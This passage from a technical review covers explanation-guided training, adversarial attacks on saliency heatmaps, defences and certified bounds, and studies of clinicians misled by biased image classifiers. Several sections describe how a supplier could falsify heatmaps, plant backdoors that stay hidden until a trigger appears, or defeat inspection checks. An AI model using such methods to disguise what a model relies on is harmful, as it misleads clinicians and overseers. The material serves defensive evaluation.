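| Remove the highlighted pixels | The class score drops sharply | The class score drops little | The result depends on what replaces the pixels |

Changing the cue gives the most direct answer because it measures the network's behavior without relying on a heatmap. A network that uses the scanner label would still pass the pixel-removal test if its heatmaps highlighted the label.

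### Diseased leaves on agar

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) ran the first of these tests on a real scientific problem. They trained networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with the fungus *Cercospora beticola*. One dataset contained ordinary colour images and the other hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots, yet the hyperspectral network reached 99 per cent balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes.

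The result seemed suspiciously good, and Grad-CAM showed that the network was using the agar, the gel on which the leaf samples lay. A biologist marked the agar as irrelevant, and the team retrained the network with a version of Ross's loss that penalises gradients at the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM computes its heatmaps. They then replaced the background of the test images with a uniform one.

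| Background of the hyperspectral images | Uncorrected network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the areas without leaf | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

With the last background, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing, while the corrected one was right 82 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that the training changed the network as well as its heatmaps. The correction may be incomplete, though, because the corrected network still lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed. It may still have used the agar a little, or the uniform backgrounds may have disrupted its classifications. On the colour images, Schramowski and colleagues say that they could not fully remove the network's use of the background.

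They also tested corrections on pictures of clothes with decoy squares like those Ross and colleagues used. Besides the gradient penalty, they tried counterexamples, which are copies of a training image with the same label but a randomised square.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 97% | 48% |
| One counterexample per image | 93% | 82% |
| Five counterexamples per image | 92% | 85% |
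| Gradient penalty | 89% | 85% |

The gradient penalty worked about as well as counterexamples, so the network didn't get around it in the way described above. Counterexamples are safer in principle because they train the network's predictions directly, but someone has to know how to alter the cue realistically, which is harder for, say, a patient's posture than for a grey square.

In a third experiment, on photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection, the network had learned to recognise horses by a source tag in the corner. After retraining, the heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, and accuracy fell from 78 to 73 per cent. Accuracy may have fallen because the tag had also helped on the test photographs, but other effects of retraining could explain the drop too.

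### Choosing a loss and paying for annotations

*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) uses rectangular boxes because exact outlines are expensive to draw. It compares four losses on PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two collections of everyday photographs that can each contain several objects. The Energy loss is the negative of mass accuracy, computed from the positive scores. The L1 loss is the average absolute difference between the box and the heatmap, with the heatmap scaled to a maximum of 1. Per-pixel cross-entropy rewards high scores throughout the box and ignores the rest of the image. RRR*, which generalises Ross's penalty to other attribution methods, penalises only the scores outside the box.

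For an image of four pixels with a box around the first two, the losses are as follows.

| Heatmap | Energy | L1 | Cross-entropy | RRR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.1, 0, 0 | −1 | 0.23 | 1.15 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

If the object fills only the first pixel and the second shows grass, the first heatmap is the best of the three, but the L1 loss and cross-entropy both push the network to highlight the grass too. Cross-entropy also gives a perfect score to a heatmap that covers the entire image.

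In the experiments, the Energy loss gave the best trade-off between mass accuracy and classification performance, as expected from a loss that optimises mass accuracy directly. L1 gave the best trade-off for IoU. A more useful result is that the Energy loss tolerates sloppy annotation. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by up to 50 per cent during training, results with the Energy loss hardly changed, while those with L1 became markedly worse.

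Training with boxes on only 25 images, 1 per cent of the VOC training set, raised mass accuracy by up to 23 percentage points. The F1 score, which combines the share of objects the network finds with the share of its predictions that are correct, fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10 per cent of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them.

The results also depended on the network and attribution method. At the last layer, guidance improved the heatmaps of every type of network tested. At the pixel level, it worked best for B-cos networks, which compute each prediction as a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that vary from image to image. The best B-cos network had a mass accuracy of 71.7 per cent and an F1 score of 79.4. An ordinary ResNet-50 explained by gradient times input had a mass accuracy of 55.8 per cent and an F1 score of 69.0.

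These overlap scores come from the same attribution method that the training optimised, so they can't show whether the networks improved. Training B-cos heatmaps at a deeper layer also improved the pixel-level heatmaps, which the loss had not targeted. This is closer to an independent check, but both heatmaps came from the same method.

### Birds on the wrong background

Rao and colleagues also tested what happens when a cue reverses. In the training images of Waterbirds-100, an artificial dataset, landbirds always appear on land and waterbirds on water. In the test images, each kind is equally likely to appear on either background. The researchers drew boxes for 1 per cent of the training images and used the Energy loss. The next table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over four runs for guided networks and two for unguided ones.

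| Network | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, unguided | 43.4 | 37.2 | 68.7 |
| B-cos, guided at the pixels | 56.1 | 40.4 | 71.2 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, unguided | 53.7 | 39.6 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, guided at the pixels | 47.9 | 42.4 | 71.2 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, guided at the last layer | 60.7 | 56.1 | 78.1 |

Guidance at the last layer clearly made the ordinary network less dependent on the background, although it still misclassified about four in ten birds on the wrong background. Applying the same loss at the pixels had almost no effect overall and may have made the network worse on waterbirds on land. The results varied by several points between runs. Anders and colleagues proved that pixel gradients can change without much effect on predictions for real images, so a pixel-level penalty may be easier to satisfy without changing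 what the network uses. Noisy heatmaps are also hard to optimise, which Rao and colleagues suggest as another reason for the weak pixel-level results on photographs.

In a reversed version of the task, the networks classified the background and were guided away from the bird. The B-cos network's accuracy rose from 80.1 to 83.6 per cent. The gain therefore doesn't depend on birds being easier to recognise than backgrounds.

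### Replacing the human annotator

Two newer methods do without human annotations. ALIGN, from Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, trains a small second network, the masker, alongside the classifier. The masker produces a mask $M$ for each image $x$, and its main loss is

$$\big(f_y(x \odot M) - f_y(x \odot (1 - M)) - 1\big)^2$$

where $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class and $\odot$ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel. The loss is lowest when the classifier is certain of the class from the masked region and gives it no probability without that region. Two further terms keep the mask small and smooth. In alternate steps, the classifier learns to make its Grad-CAM heatmaps match the mask.

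ALIGN's weakness is that its mask contains no outside knowledge about which evidence is legitimate. If the classifier used a scanner label, that label would be an ideal mask because it is small, compact and sufficient for the prediction. ALIGN could then strengthen the classifier's reliance on the label, which is the kind of error explanation-guided training is meant to correct.

Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN with a ResNet-18 on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, and on Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife pictures from automatic cameras at four locations. On test images from the same source as the training images, ALIGN was more accurate than all six competing methods in six of eight cases. On average, it was 1.4 points more accurate than ordinary training.

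Training on one source and testing on another is a better test of whether the network had stopped using backgrounds. On VLCS, ALIGN was the most accurate of the five methods in 8 of 12 such pairings. On Terra Incognita, it was the most accurate in only 1 of 12 and beat ordinary training in only 6, though it had the highest AUROC in 6. A method that removes background cues should help most on Terra Incognita, because each wildlife camera records much the same scenery in every picture. These results do not fit the claim by Hong and colleagues that ALIGN consistently outperforms its competitors on new sources.

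They also ran the pixel-removal test, using the same Grad-CAM heatmaps as in training. In seven of eight cases, removing the highlighted pixels lowered the probability of the correct class more after training with ALIGN than after ordinary training. At one camera location, the drop was 51.7 points with ALIGN and 35.6 without it. ALIGN's heatmaps therefore probably reflect what the model relies on, but the test can't show whether they highlight the animal or its surroundings.

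Training with poor masks can give lower accuracy than training with none. When Hong and colleagues used outlines from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, accuracy on all four VLCS collections was 0.1 to 2.7 points lower than without any mask.

The other method, from *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), combines guidance with adversarial training and penalises changes in both the prediction and the Grad-CAM heatmap. It uses a greyscale copy of the image as a guide, which treats bright pixels as important. This seems unsuitable when the object is darker than its background, such as a black dog in the snow.

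They compared the method with ordinary training and six other methods, using a ResNet-50 on the same two benchmarks. The method had the highest accuracy on attacked images in all eight cases. The averages below show where this gain came from.

| Training | Accuracy on attacked images, average of eight cases |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.1% |
| Full method | 56.5% |
| Full method without the greyscale guide | 58.1% |

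The adversarial training produced the robustness, and the guide added nothing to it on average. Chen and colleagues say the guide is worth having because it improves the explanations. In their pixel-removal tests, however, removing the highlighted pixels had a larger effect with the guide in four of eight cases and a smaller effect in the other four. Keeping only the highlighted pixels preserved the prediction better with the guide in just two of eight cases.

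On VLCS, the method also had the best average rank when trained on one collection and tested on another, but the table behind this ranking appears to contain an error. SGDrop and DRE, the two competitors closest to the full method by average rank, each have exactly the same accuracy in both directions for three pairs of collections. DRE, for example, scores 34.75 per cent when trained on Caltech101 and tested on SUN09, and the same the other way round.

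A smaller experiment suggests that human knowledge still matters. Chen and colleagues replaced the greyscale guide with regions labelled by people and tested the network on three datasets it had not seen in training. Accuracy rose from 38.2 to 40.2 per cent on one, from 39.0 to 45.4 per cent on another and from 46.6 to 56.8 per cent on the third. Neither this study nor the ALIGN study checked a trained network with an attribution method that was not used in its training.

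### When the expert's region leaves something out

Explanation-guided training can also make a network ignore valid evidence. Suppose patients have a disease whenever they show at least one of two signs. Each sign occurs independently in half of all patients, but experts know only the first and mark only that region. A network that sees both signs can always be right. If training confines it to the marked region, it has to guess for the half of patients without the first sign, so it will be wrong for a quarter of all patients.

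Hong and colleagues prove in general that when a mask omits part of the relevant object, the best predictor using only the remaining part cannot have a lower expected error on data from the same source than the best predictor using the whole object. Its expected error is higher if the omitted part carries additional information. The same reasoning applies to useful evidence outside the object. Medical images may contain such evidence, since the mammography networks studied by Makino and colleagues used fine detail outside the regions that radiologists marked, and nobody knows whether that detail is a sign of disease.

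A loss of accuracy after guidance doesn't show whether the model stopped using a spurious cue or a valid sign, because removing either lowers accuracy on data from the same source. The agar in the leaf experiment helped predict infection in the laboratory, but it would be useless in a field. Rao and colleagues found that better overlap usually came with somewhat reduced classification performance on photographs, where context such as a rider next to a bicycle is often informative.

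Training on annotated regions doesn't have to make a model less accurate. In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that training vision models to imitate human explanations also made them more accurate. This may be easier with everyday photographs than with medical images. The label of a photograph usually names an object that people can see and mark, whereas the label of a medical image may come from a biopsy and record a diagnosis that no radiologist could have made from the image.

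Ross and colleagues chose a penalty over deleting the marked pixels partly because human annotations may be imprecise. They also propose a procedure that needs no annotations, in which they train a network, find the pixels with the largest gradients in each image and train another network with a penalty on those pixels. They repeat this to get networks that rely on different evidence, and stop when accuracy collapses or the explanations no longer change. On the tiny pictures, the first two networks learned the two valid rules, and the third was inaccurate. Experts can then inspect the accurate networks and choose between them. A hospital could also test each X-ray network on images from elsewhere, which might show whether evidence outside the radiologists' outlines is specific to its own images or a sign the radiologists missed.

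## Trials of defences and guarantees

Adversarial training makes it much harder to manipulate heatmaps by altering images, but it considerably reduces accuracy. In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) compared it with defences built specifically for heatmaps and found that adversarial training usually worked better. It doesn't stop a dishonest supplier, however, who can even deliver a false heatmap with a mathematical guarantee of stability.

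### Adversarial training against heatmap attacks

Adversarial training solves one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the inner step looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises the loss without changing any pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The outer step then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Because the steps alternate, the network always trains on attacks against its current weights.

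Ordinary adversarial training attacks only the prediction. Hahnemann and colleagues also built versions that attack the heatmap in the inner step and penalise changes to it in the outer step. The simplest uses the loss

$$\mathcal L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x), y\big) + \lambda\, d\big(h_\theta(\tilde x),\, h_{\theta'}(x)\big)$$

Here CE is the usual classification loss, $\tilde x$ is the perturbed image, $d$ is the mean squared difference and $\theta'$ denotes the weights before the defence. The network learns to give the perturbed image the same heatmap that the original network gave the clean image. The researchers decided against using expert masks as the reference because they are rarely available and could force the network to use human categories. The defence therefore aims for stable heatmaps, whether or not they align with expert masks.

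The researchers tested Grad-CAM on ResNet20, a small convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 images. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels and tried to move the heatmap onto a square. Seven people judged whether sample heatmaps were close to the square, and the researchers chose the distance threshold for a successful attack that best matched these judgements. The fooling rate is the share of attacked images whose heatmaps fall within this threshold. The researchers also tuned the attack separately for each defended network, so each defence was tested against an attacker who knew about it.

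The table includes three common forms of ordinary adversarial training (PGD, TRADES and MART) and their heatmap versions, marked with an X. RAR is an older form of heatmap adversarial training. ATEX and CRC train on perturbed images that are not worst-case attacks. The X versions and RAR were trained against the same attack used to measure the fooling rate. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Fooling rate when the attacker keeps the prediction | Accuracy when the attacker changes the prediction and keeps the heatmap |
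|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 76.1 | 0.3 | 35.0 |
| TRADES | 79.8 | 0.3 | 31.2 |
| MART | 74.6 | 0.1 | 38.0 |
| X-PGD | 71.0 | 99.9 | 0.2 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| X-MART | 83.5 | 69.2 | 13.4 |
| RAR | 87.1 | 98.3 | 0.3 |
| ATEX | 87.8 | 30.8 | 2.6 |
| CRC | 77.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 |

Ordinary adversarial training almost eliminated the fooling but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12 to 17 percentage points. It also worked against an attacker who tried to produce any different heatmap rather than the square. With a defence, the mean squared change in the heatmap fell from 0.33 to about 0.02.

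In the last column, an attacker who wanted a wrong prediction with a familiar heatmap still cut the accuracy of these networks from 75–80 per cent to 31–38 per cent. Even with the best of these defences, a doctor could not treat a normal-looking heatmap as a sign that nobody had tampered with the image.

Training against the heatmap attack often protected poorly against it. X-PGD failed on nearly every image, but the same method had a fooling rate of at most 1.6 per cent after training against attacks that changed the prediction. This may be because an attacker who wants to keep the prediction pushes the image toward its correct class. Such images are easier to classify than clean ones, so training on them doesn't make the network resist changes to its output. Tuning may also have contributed, because Hahnemann and colleagues found no satisfactory settings for most of the heatmap versions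 against this attack.

X-TRADES was the exception among the specialised training methods. It protected heatmaps as well as ordinary adversarial training did and kept 8 to 13 points more accuracy, but it left predictions almost unprotected against attack. Someone who cared only about heatmaps might still prefer it. The researchers' conclusion that specialised training brings little or no benefit is therefore fair only for users who need to protect both heatmaps and predictions.

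The heatmap versions also took about six times as long per pass through the training data, at roughly 600 seconds compared with 91 to 96. ATEX took 757 seconds per pass and needed 200 passes instead of 10, for a total of about 42 hours instead of 15 minutes.

### The heatmap that never changes

A defence can make heatmaps perfectly stable by making them useless. RAR's heatmap penalty compares two heatmaps from the same network:

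$$\lambda\, d\big(h_\theta(x),\, h_\theta(\tilde x)\big)$$

If the network gives every image the same heatmap, the penalty is zero, and no attacker can move the heatmap at all. Hahnemann and colleagues point out that earlier studies would have missed this, because they measured only how far an attack moved the heatmaps of the defended network. This measure is called vulnerability. They add a second measure, fidelity, which compares the heatmaps of the original network $\theta'$ and the defended network $\theta^*$ on clean images:

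$$\text{vulnerability} = \mathbb E\, d\big(h_{\theta^*}(\tilde x), h_{\theta^*}(x)\big), \qquad \text{fidelity} = \mathbb E\, d\big(h_{\theta'}(x), h_{\theta^*}(x)\big)$$

Vulnerability and fidelity are both distances, so lower values are better. Suppose heatmaps have four cells, and the original network highlights the first cell for one image and the last cell for another. If the defended network always highlights the first cell, its vulnerability is 0 because its heatmap never changes. Its fidelity is 0 for the first image and (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5 for the second. The average of 0.25 shows that the defended network's heatmaps no longer match the original's.

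Ordinary adversarial training had a fidelity of 0.036 to 0.047, so it did not produce constant heatmaps. Hahnemann and colleagues call the changes to the heatmaps minimal, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. Vulnerability to the attack with the square was only 0.013 to 0.014 after training, so the defence changed the heatmaps of untouched images about three times as much as the attacker then could. The clean heatmaps from before and after the defence also had an SSIM of only 0.50 to 0.58.

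Whether this is a loss depends on what the network now uses, which fidelity doesn't measure. If the original network relied on a scanner label and adversarial training removed that reliance, the heatmap should change, and the fidelity score would get worse. The study includes no pixel-removal test, which might have shown what the network now uses.

The trial covers only one dataset, one architecture and one attribution method, partly because repeating it would take about 16,000 hours on a fast graphics card. The researchers expect the results to hold for larger images but did not test this. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, while an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 values, so the same limit per pixel lets an attacker change many more values.

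### Lower curvature through larger training steps

The theorem by Dombrowski and colleagues suggests another defence, making the network's output less curved. Penalising curvature during training takes a lot of computation. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, propose to get a similar effect without that extra computation by raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

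A model with a single weight $w$ and loss $\tfrac12 a w^2$ shows why this might work. The curvature of the loss is $a$, and a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ to $(1 - \eta a)w$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $a = 30$, each step multiplies $w$ by −2, so training diverges. With $a = 15$, the factor is −0.5 and training converges. Training can converge only where $a$ is below $2/\eta$, so a larger learning rate rules out sharply curved solutions.

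This concerns curvature with respect to the weights, whereas heatmaps depend on curvature with respect to the pixels. The two are related because the first layer multiplies weights by pixels, so a small change in one can often have the same effect as a small change in the other. Mehrpanah and colleagues combine earlier results into a bound that, in simplified form, is

$$\mathbb E\big[\lambda_{\max}(H_x)\big] \lesssim \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{2}{\eta}$$

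The left side is the largest curvature with respect to the pixels. The number $c$ depends on the sizes of the weights and the layers' outputs, and the argument relies on the assumption that $c$ does not fall when the learning rate rises.

The bound falls as $\eta$ rises, but this doesn't prove that the curvature falls. If the bound is 10 at a low learning rate and 5 at a high one, the curvatures could still be 2 and 4. The experiments are therefore more important than the proof.

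Mehrpanah and colleagues trained ResNet50 from scratch on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. For each image, they searched for the perturbation that turned the heatmap furthest from its original direction. The sensitivity is essentially $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two heatmaps.

| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|---|
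| Ordinary learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 36° |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 6° |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 6° |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 12° |
| Softplus instead of ReLU from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 6° |
| Softplus instead of ReLU after training | 10% | 0.00 | 0° |

The high learning rate did about as well as the gradient penalty, which made training about four times slower. The high learning rate also raised accuracy, unlike adversarial training in the KIT experiments.

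The last row concerns β-smoothing, Dombrowski and colleagues' proposal to compute heatmaps from a smoothed copy of the network. At the setting tested here, the smoothed copy's heatmaps were perfectly stable, but the copy classified no better than chance.

The attack in these experiments may have been too weak. It took only ten steps, while Hahnemann and colleagues found that their own attack needed at least 200 before the heatmap stopped moving toward the target. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, where the high learning rate lowered the sensitivity of vanilla gradient from 0.35 to 0.24, while adversarial training lowered it to 0.18. The sensitivity of Integrated Gradients rose slightly, from 0.11 to 0.14.

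For each patch of an image, a vision transformer assigns all the patches attention weights $a_i$ that add up to 1. Their entropy, $-\sum_i a_i \log a_i$, is highest when the weights are equal and lowest when one patch gets all the weight. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the entropy of an attention map limits how far the map can change. If the entropy must stay near the maximum, every possible map is nearly uniform, so an attacker can't change much, but the map, like a constant heatmap, also shows almost nothing about which patches matter.

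A high learning rate concentrates attention, which makes the map more informative but also easier to change. On Imagenette, a transformer's average attention entropy fell from 5.26 to 5.03, against a maximum of 5.27. Sensitivity at least doubled for three of the five kinds of attention map tested. For attention rollout, which combines the maps of successive layers, it rose from 0.12 to 0.35.

Mehrpanah and colleagues then removed the rule that the attention weights must add up to 1. In this modified transformer, the high learning rate lowered the sensitivity of three kinds of attention map, including rollout (from 0.29 to 0.17), but raised that of another from 0.73 to 1.01. Four of the five kinds were still more sensitive than in the standard transformer with an ordinary learning rate. Developers also can't reuse pretrained weights with this modification, which makes it unattractive for hospitals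 with little data.

### Certified bounds

A failed attack proves little, because a better one might succeed. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, instead calculate a limit that no attack of a given size can exceed. Suppose each pixel may vary by up to $\epsilon$, and let $T$ be the set of all images this allows. The explanation is robust to degree $\delta$ if, for every pixel $i$,

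$$\Big|\max_{x \in T}\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial x_i} - \min_{x \in T}\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial x_i}\Big| \le \delta_i$$

$\mathcal L$ can be the score of the predicted class or another function of the output. Nobody can check every image in $T$, so the method calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron could take, layer by layer, and then does the same for the gradient in the backward pass.

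For a network with one neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$, and an image in which both pixels are 0.5, the sum inside the ReLU lies between 0.2 and 0.8 if each pixel can change by up to 0.1. The sum stays positive, so the gradient is always (2, −1) and no attack within this limit can alter the heatmap. If each pixel can change by up to 0.4, the sum lies between −0.7 and 1.7, and the ReLU may switch off. The method then bounds the first component of the gradient between 0 and 2 and the second between −1 and 0.

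To rule out a particular false heatmap, Wicker and colleagues find the point within these ranges that is closest to it. If the attacker wants the gradient (0, 3), the closest point is (0, 0), with a mean squared difference of 4.5. No attack can succeed if success requires a difference of at most 1.

The calculation takes only about as much computation as running the network four times, but the ranges can be much too wide because range arithmetic treats quantities as independent even when they aren't. For an $x$ between 0 and 1, it can give $x - x$ a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Such errors can build up over the layers, so a wide range doesn't show that an attack exists.

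Wicker and colleagues therefore also train networks to have narrow ranges. They tested six datasets, from financial tables to colour medical images, and theirs was the only training method that produced certifiable explanations on all six. On a small two-dimensional dataset, they show that a very strict constraint turns the network into a linear classifier. The gradient of a linear classifier's score is the same for every image, so its heatmap has a perfect certificate but can't change when the disease is in the other lung. This constant heatmap is faithful to the network, but the network is too simple for the task.

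The basic method assumes that each layer computes weighted sums and that each neuron's output never falls when its input rises. Standard vision transformers break both assumptions, because attention multiplies quantities that depend on the image, and GELU, their usual activation function, dips slightly before it rises. The certificate covers the gradient with respect to the pixels, so it doesn't directly apply to Grad-CAM.

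Wicker and colleagues offer a second certificate for changes to the weights. It lets each weight $W$ vary between $W - \gamma|W|$ and $W + \gamma|W|$, so with $\gamma = 0.1$ a weight of 2 can range from 1.8 to 2.2. This could cover the small errors from rounding the weights to save memory. It doesn't cover a supplier retraining the network, because retraining can move the weights outside this range.

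The toy networks $f = 2x_1$ and $g = 2x_1 + 50x_2$, which agree on every real image, show how little this helps. The weight of $x_2$ in $f$ is zero, and any percentage of zero is zero, so no value of $\gamma$ makes the certificate for $f$ include $g$. $g$ can also have its own certificate, because it is linear and its gradient stays at (2, 50) however much the image changes. Its heatmap is therefore perfectly stable, but it still highlights a pixel that contributed nothing to the prediction.

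### Checks on the supplier

A network's resistance to altered images is separate from how accurately its heatmaps show what it relies on. Heo and colleagues moved a network's heatmaps while training it adversarially, so evidence of adversarial training doesn't show that a supplier hasn't manipulated the heatmaps.

A hospital with enough labelled images could carry out adversarial training itself after delivery. This might also weaken a manipulation that the supplier had built in, though none of the experiments described here tested that. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, the X versions have a loss term that uses the delivered network's clean heatmaps as its reference, so they would help to preserve those heatmaps even if they were false.

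Access to the original network would allow a direct comparison of heatmaps, and the fidelity measure is well suited to this. A large difference would justify further questions but would not prove fraud. In the KIT experiments, adversarial training without any intent to manipulate the heatmaps reduced the similarity of clean heatmaps to between 0.50 and 0.58, and Watson and colleagues found clear differences when only the random seed changed.

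A small difference doesn't prove that a network hasn't been manipulated either. Noppel built backdoored networks whose predictions and heatmaps stay normal until the trigger appears, and then become whatever the attacker chose. Comparisons on clean images would not reveal the backdoor. Noppel's list of defences therefore includes monitoring the model and checking its inputs during use, as well as inspecting the model beforehand.

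He also describes a composite attack, in which poisoned training data plants a backdoor for the prediction and a separate perturbation of each image disguises the heatmap. Here the attacker doesn't control the training, so an honest developer could still use adversarial training. That defence might block the disguise and leave the backdoor visible in the heatmap, but this would need testing.

A comparison of several attribution methods is harder to defeat if the hospital chooses the methods after the model is delivered. Hahnemann and colleagues note that there are at least 150 explanation methods and that a defender could pick some at random, so the attacker would have to guess which. The selection should include methods that are not gradient-based, because Anders and colleagues misled several gradient-based methods at once.

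A hospital should also know that the heatmap on the screen came from the stated method. If it has the network's weights, it can compute the heatmap itself. If the supplier keeps the weights secret, a cryptographic proof could in principle show that a particular network and method produced the heatmap. This would stop someone from substituting another picture, but not from altering the network. Viering and colleagues, for example, altered a network so that genuine Grad-CAM produced smiley faces.

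### Networks that supply their own explanation

Some networks produce a heatmap as part of the prediction, so they don't need a separate attribution method. In B-cos networks, the heatmap shows the terms of the weighted sum that gives the prediction, so it always matches the calculation. But a supplier can still train the network to move its heatmap toward chosen regions, as Rao and colleagues did with bounding boxes.

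An exact heatmap can also mislead. Suppose a network scores each patch of an X-ray separately and adds up the scores, and the program first subtracts the image's average brightness, so that the brightness values of the patches always sum to zero. The supplier can then add 100 times a patch's brightness to its score without changing any prediction:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Total |
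|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness relative to the average | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Original score | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Altered score | 30 | −8 | −10 | −10 | 2 |

In the original network, only the second patch contributes evidence of disease. The altered network makes the same prediction, and its heatmap correctly shows the numbers it added up, but the first patch now dominates. This is the trick the bank used with income and tax, and it works without fooling an attribution method.

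The hospital could expose it by covering the first patch with grey before the program subtracts the average. The added terms would cancel again, and the prediction would barely change even though the heatmap gave that patch a score of 30.

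## Reader studies and official requirements for explanations

A hospital could test a suspicious heatmap by covering part of the X-ray, but it is unlikely to do so for every patient. Usually a clinician has to notice from the heatmap when the network relies on the wrong part of the image. In the largest experiment on this, a biased model's predictions made clinicians' diagnoses considerably less accurate, and heatmaps that correctly showed the irrelevant evidence the model used did little to prevent these errors. None of the experiments described here used deliberately falsified heatmaps. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the US principles on transparent medical devices call for developers to test explanations against manipulation.

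### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Jabbour and colleagues published that experiment in *JAMA* in 2023. Their 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

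Participants had a baseline accuracy of 73.0 per cent on two cases without a model. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. A random half of the participants (226) also saw heatmaps.

| What participants saw | Change from baseline, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
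| Standard model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of accuracy (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the trial leaves open whether they helped somewhat, made no difference or did slight harm. Even the top of that range would make up less than two thirds of the lost accuracy.

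The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which assigned a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

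This was a fairly favourable test for heatmaps, because they were faithful and the highlighted region was visibly wrong. Retraining the age model so that its heatmaps covered the lungs would remove the only visible warning. Clinicians would then presumably do no better, and might do worse because the heatmaps looked reassuring, but the experiment didn't test this. The participants weren't radiologists, who may be quicker to notice that a highlighted bone is irrelevant to pneumonia.

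### Following wrong advice and rejecting good advice

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested a network that nobody had deliberately biased but that still made mistakes. They recruited 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students. Each participant received three X-ray examinations of arms and hands, drawn at random from a set of 21. They decided whether each image showed a pathology, saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and decided again. Later they saw the network's diagnosis and its confidence.

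The network was right on 12 of the 21 examinations. Nine examinations showed a pathology, so a program that always answered "no pathology" would also have been right on 12. The feedback improved participants' accuracy in general, but not when the network was wrong or when students assessed examinations with a pathology. Trust in the network fell during the study, so participants may have sensed that it was poor without being able to tell which answers to reject. The effect of the heatmaps themselves is hard to isolate, because every participant saw them and a second look at an image can change a diagnosis by itself.

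Marking a false location can also sway readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the annotations and in 7 of 30 with them. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The study tested annotations rather than heatmaps, but both draw the eye to a location in a similar way.

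Experience gave less protection in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The results may not apply in practice, since the researchers simulated the product and chose its error rate, but they do show that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced readers after a run of correct ones.

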